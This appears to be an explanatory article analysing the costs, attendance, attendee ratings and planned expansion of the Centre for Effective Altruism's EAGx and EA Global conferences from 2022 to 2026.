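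EAGxNYC could not afford dinner on Saturday or Sunday, and the building was almost empty after 8pm. EAGxBerkeley had served dinner on both Friday and Saturday, but the EAGxNYC organisers believed it had not, and so expected people to come back in the evening as they had at Berkeley. They guessed that Berkeley's attached hotel explained the difference, but the dinners are a simpler explanation.

Keeping the EAGxNYC venue open late also wasted money. The team could not finish closing until everyone had left, and in the last hour there were as many staff and volunteers as attendees. The organisers thought the savings on overtime fees alone would have justified closing early.

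Dropping dinner passes the cost to attendees, although they usually pay less at a restaurant than CEA would have paid the caterer. Some people in New York were uncomfortable with the restaurant prices, and others had trouble finding anyone to eat with. The team shared a sign-up sheet for group dinners, but hardly anyone used it until the team began adding a time and place. Several people then signed up and had productive conversations over dinner.

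## Did costs, event numbers and results change between 2022 and 2024?

The number of EAGx conferences CEA supported rose by one each year from 2022 to 2024, and its cost per in-person attendee fell by almost a third from 2023 to 2024. Most of the figures come from CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGx events | 9 | 10 | 11 |
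| People attending in person | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | 2,866 |
| Net in-person cost per attendee | no comparable figure | $845 | $580 |
| Share of costs covered by attendees | no comparable figure | 4% | 9% |
| Likelihood to recommend (0–10) | similar to 2024 | similar to 2024 | 8.9 |

The attendance figure is from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, a review of 2025 that counts each person once, even if they went to several EAGx conferences.

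### Which conferences took place

The eleven conferences in 2024 were the online EAGxVirtual and events in Mexico City, Austin, Copenhagen, Utrecht, Toronto, Berkeley, Berlin, Bengaluru, Sydney and Singapore. Toronto and Berkeley were provisional when CEA published *Upcoming EA conferences in 2024* early in the year, but both had dates and venues by the time it published *Upcoming EA conferences in 2024 and 2025* (2024). Berkeley almost certainly went ahead, because the total is only eleven if it is included.

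CEA had also hoped to hold an EAGxLondon, because the UK has many students who are new to effective altruism and would not get into EA Global. A university tentatively agreed to host it in late March, then asked to move the date. It had nothing free in April either, and the team had too little time to find another venue. The later schedule did not include London.

The 2023 conferences included events in New York, Melbourne, Berlin, Warsaw, Cambridge, the Philippines and Latin America, as well as the online EAGxVirtual on 17–19 November. In a comment late that year, CEA counted nine EAGx events. If that count was for 2023, it probably left out EAGxVirtual.

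EAGx conferences probably drew at least as many people in person in 2022 as in 2024, even though there were more conferences in 2024. The ten in-person conferences of 2024 drew about 290 people each. In the second half of 2022, CEA counted 3,568 attendees, apparently including those at EAGxVirtual. Even if 1,500 of them were online, the five in-person conferences in that period would have averaged more than 400 people each. Another 400 or so attended the Prague conference earlier in 2022, and there were other conferences in that part of the year too.

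AnonymousEAForumAccount noted that attendance at EAGxBerlin fell considerably in 2023 because the team had less money and had to limit numbers. Attendance in Australia hardly changed. CEA later described 2023 and 2024 as years of moderate decline in engagement with most of its programmes.

### How much of the fall was a saving?

The net cost per attendee fell by $265 between 2023 and 2024, partly because attendees paid more of the bill. If the shares in the table apply to the in-person conferences, the gross costs were roughly:

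- 2023: $845 ÷ 0.96 ≈ $880, of which attendees paid about $35
- 2024: $580 ÷ 0.91 ≈ $640, of which attendees paid about $57

About $240 of the $265 therefore came from lower costs, and only about $20 from attendees paying more. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, reported similar numbers. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) says CEA reduced per-attendee costs from about $900 to about $600. The report doesn't specify which events this covers, but EA Global cost far more per attendee, so the figures must be for EAGx.

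CEA attributes the fall in average cost per person to closer control of budgets, shared recording equipment and harder bargaining over venues. But the average can also fall because conferences move to cheaper cities, even if costs in each city stay the same. Suppose one conference costs $1,000 per person and another of the same size costs $500, for an average of $750. If both of the next year's conferences are in $500 cities, the average drops by a third.

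The most obvious candidate is New York, which had an EAGx in 2023 but not in 2024, but its effect was probably small. If about 3,000 people attended in person in 2023, removing EAGxNYC's $500,000 and 510 attendees would lower the gross average from $880 to about $860 per attendee. Other changes of city could also have affected the average, and not all in the same direction. Warsaw, which was cheap, dropped out after 2023, and Copenhagen, Toronto and Berkeley joined in 2024.

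Comparing the same region in both years avoids some of this problem, but the results are mixed. According to the *EAGxLATAM 2024 retrospective*, the Latin American conference produced more than 1,500 connections at a cost per connection 63% below the previous year's. The conference saved money partly by not recording any talks. In Australia, the cost per attendee rose. Most of the overall fall was probably a real saving, but it's hard to be more exact without a list of costs for every conference.

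If CEA's average costs per attendee include travel grants, giving fewer grants lowers those averages partly by making attendees pay more of their own travel costs. CEA doesn't list this among its reasons for the 2024 drop, and it had already announced the main cut to grants before 2023 began.

In late 2022, CEA calculated that EAGx cost $880 per person, which matches the gross estimate for 2023, but the two figures measure different things. The 2022 figure includes CEA staff and organiser time, and apparently some online attendees, who cost little. Without the time, it falls to about $730. Also excluding 1,000 online attendees would raise it to around $1,000. The cost per person could therefore have either fallen a lot or risen between 2022 and 2023.

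### The larger savings at EA Global

EA Global's average gross cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024, and its net cost per attendee fell from about $1,900 to $1,300. Attendees paid $675,000 in 2024, or 16% of the cost, up from $282,000, or 4.7%, in 2023. This increase accounted for about a third of the fall in net cost, a much larger share than at EAGx.

CEA saved the most in London, where it spent $1.7 million on the venue and catering for about 1,500 people in 2023 and $800,000 for about 1,400 in 2024. The cost per person fell from roughly $1,130 to $570. In Boston, where CEA used the same venue both years, it saved more than $260,000 on food and drink by cutting two dinners, reducing snacks and negotiating. It also saved about $55,000 on audiovisual services there by removing one stage. Only a couple of people complained in the survey that there were too few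 talks.

In 2024 every EA Global cost less than $1.5 million, well below CEA's target of $2 million. Gross cost per attendee was 80% of the previous year's, close to CEA's hope of running the conferences for 75% of the money. CEA was still far from Nathan's rough aim of a $500 net cost. Some of the saving was offset by higher salary costs, which these figures exclude. For example, CEA hired a full-time production associate to do work it used to buy from a production company.

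The EAGx series remained much cheaper than EA Global. In 2024, EAGx attendees made about nine new connections each, at a gross cost of roughly $71 per connection, while EA Global attendees made about 9.4 each, at roughly $170. EA Global's higher cost may still be justified, because it admits people who are further into this kind of work, and a favour from one of them may be worth more.

### What attendees reported, and who was missing

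Attendees' ratings suggest that the cuts did not badly damage the conferences. EAGx's average likelihood to recommend was 8.9 in 2024, and CEA describes the scores for 2022 and 2023 as similar. Attendees also typically thought an EAGx was five or six times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. EA Global's rating was about 8.8, higher than in 2023, although its attendees made slightly fewer connections.

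This is reasonable evidence that people who came still found the conferences useful. But an average can hide a decline at one conference. In Australia, the rating fell from 9.3 in 2022 to 8.53 in 2023, according to CEA (the organisers' own figure was 8.63). The surveys also leave out people who didn't attend, including those who couldn't afford to travel, so the ratings don't measure how much anyone lost by missing a conference. Around 50 applicants cancelled their places at a later conference in Mexico City because of limited funding.

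Career changes take longer to appear, so CEA sends another survey three to four months after each conference. About 5–10% of attendees answer it. If the in-person EAGx attendees of 2024 responded at that rate, CEA heard from roughly 140 to 290 of them. People with a success to report may be more likely to reply.

One study, the *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024), used a comparison group and found no change in attendees' behaviour or attitudes after six months. This is a reason not to take the ratings at face value, but a survey of typical attendees can easily miss rare, large effects. In CEA's study of late 2022, the three best stories from each event made up 20–55% of the value it found in attendees' accounts. A conference could therefore be worth its cost even if it changed only a few attendees.

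Several of the reported successes concern AI safety. After EAGxSingapore in 2022, one attendee said the conference had led to a grant for independent research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and given them the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, which accepted them. At EAGxAustin in 2024, a group of AI safety organisers met and later held a larger meeting. Another attendee there heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied. At EA Global in the Bay Area that year, a law professor met a state legislator and began working with them on an AI liability bill, and two other attendees found jobs or fellowships at AI safety organisations. CEA chose these stories as illustrations, so they don't show how common such outcomes are, or whether they became rarer after the cuts.

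### Smaller events and the growth of 2025

In 2024 CEA also began supporting EA Summits, which are smaller and cheaper than EAGx conferences and often last one day. CEA uses them to test whether a place could support an EAGx before spending much there. According to CEA's *Announcing EA Summits*, strong attendance at the first Summits in Brazil and Nigeria led CEA to plan full EAGx conferences in both countries for 2025. Interest in South Africa was lower than expected. The Brazilian team kept costs down partly by getting the Brazilian Vegetarian Society to donate the food.

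Adding events can also save money on travel. CEA's events staff pointed out that many people travel a long way to the nearest EAGx, and that their travel sometimes costs more than another conference would. CEA applied this reasoning in Latin America, where it reduced travel support for Mexico City so it could fund several events in the region. The Mexico City organisers thought this was worthwhile, even though fewer people could come from other countries.

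CEA aimed to attract 5,000 people to EAGx conferences and Summits in 2025, up from about 3,000. It counted 3,238 people at EAGx, including a student summit in London, and 1,095 at Summits, or 4,333 in all. These figures count repeat visitors to the same kind of event only once, so total attendance was higher. CEA probably still missed its target, because reaching 5,000 would have taken nearly 670 repeat visits.

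Summits added the most attendees, 686, as the number of events rose from three to nine. EA Global grew by 28%, from 2,294 people to 2,943. EAGx grew by 372 people, or 13% (CEA reported 20%, which doesn't match its own figures). CEA's total spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*. One EA Global in 2025 had the series' lowest cost per attendee in four years.

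Budgets for individual EAGx events also fell. In a comment under *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025*, Malone (2025), one of CEA's EAGx coordinators, put the cost of an EAGx in 2024–2025 at $70,000 to $280,000, including travel support and organisers' pay. Two years earlier, CEA had given a range of $150,000 to $500,000. Summits cost $10,000 to $30,000. Luck, such as having a student organiser who can book a cheap university building, can change the projected cost by 30% and determine whether CEA funds the event.

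Some of these budgets depend on unpaid work. Malone wrote that most organisers receive a fair wage and that nobody should feel pressured to volunteer, but he acknowledged that CEA's ability to support a Summit can depend on whether an organiser is willing to take less pay.

Higher attendance also helped lower the cost per person. James Herbert, who led the team for EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, reported 517 attendees at €387 each, compared with 380 at €586 each at the Dutch conference in Utrecht the year before. In total, Amsterdam cost about €200,000, some €23,000 less than Utrecht. Attendees at both conferences made about ten new connections each.

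CEA scheduled at least nine EAGx conferences for 2026. The first three were Mexico City, Stockholm and Washington DC, and *Upcoming conferences*, CEA's list of events from August onwards, lists six more in Berkeley, Singapore, India, Oxford, Berlin and Australasia. CEA also planned at least 13 Summits, in cities from Helsinki to Lusaka. It aimed to increase participation in its programmes by 10–15% that year, less than it had achieved in 2025, because it wanted to spend more time preparing for faster growth from 2027.

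Travel support has recovered much less clearly. In its notices for 2023 and early 2024, CEA repeated its advice to plan without a grant. It left that advice out of the notice for late 2024, though it could still help only "a small number" of applicants. For 2025, it planned to give more travel grants for EA Global, but it doesn't seem to have published its spending on travel grants since then. *EA Global 2026 applications now open* still offered only "limited support" to people who could not otherwise attend.
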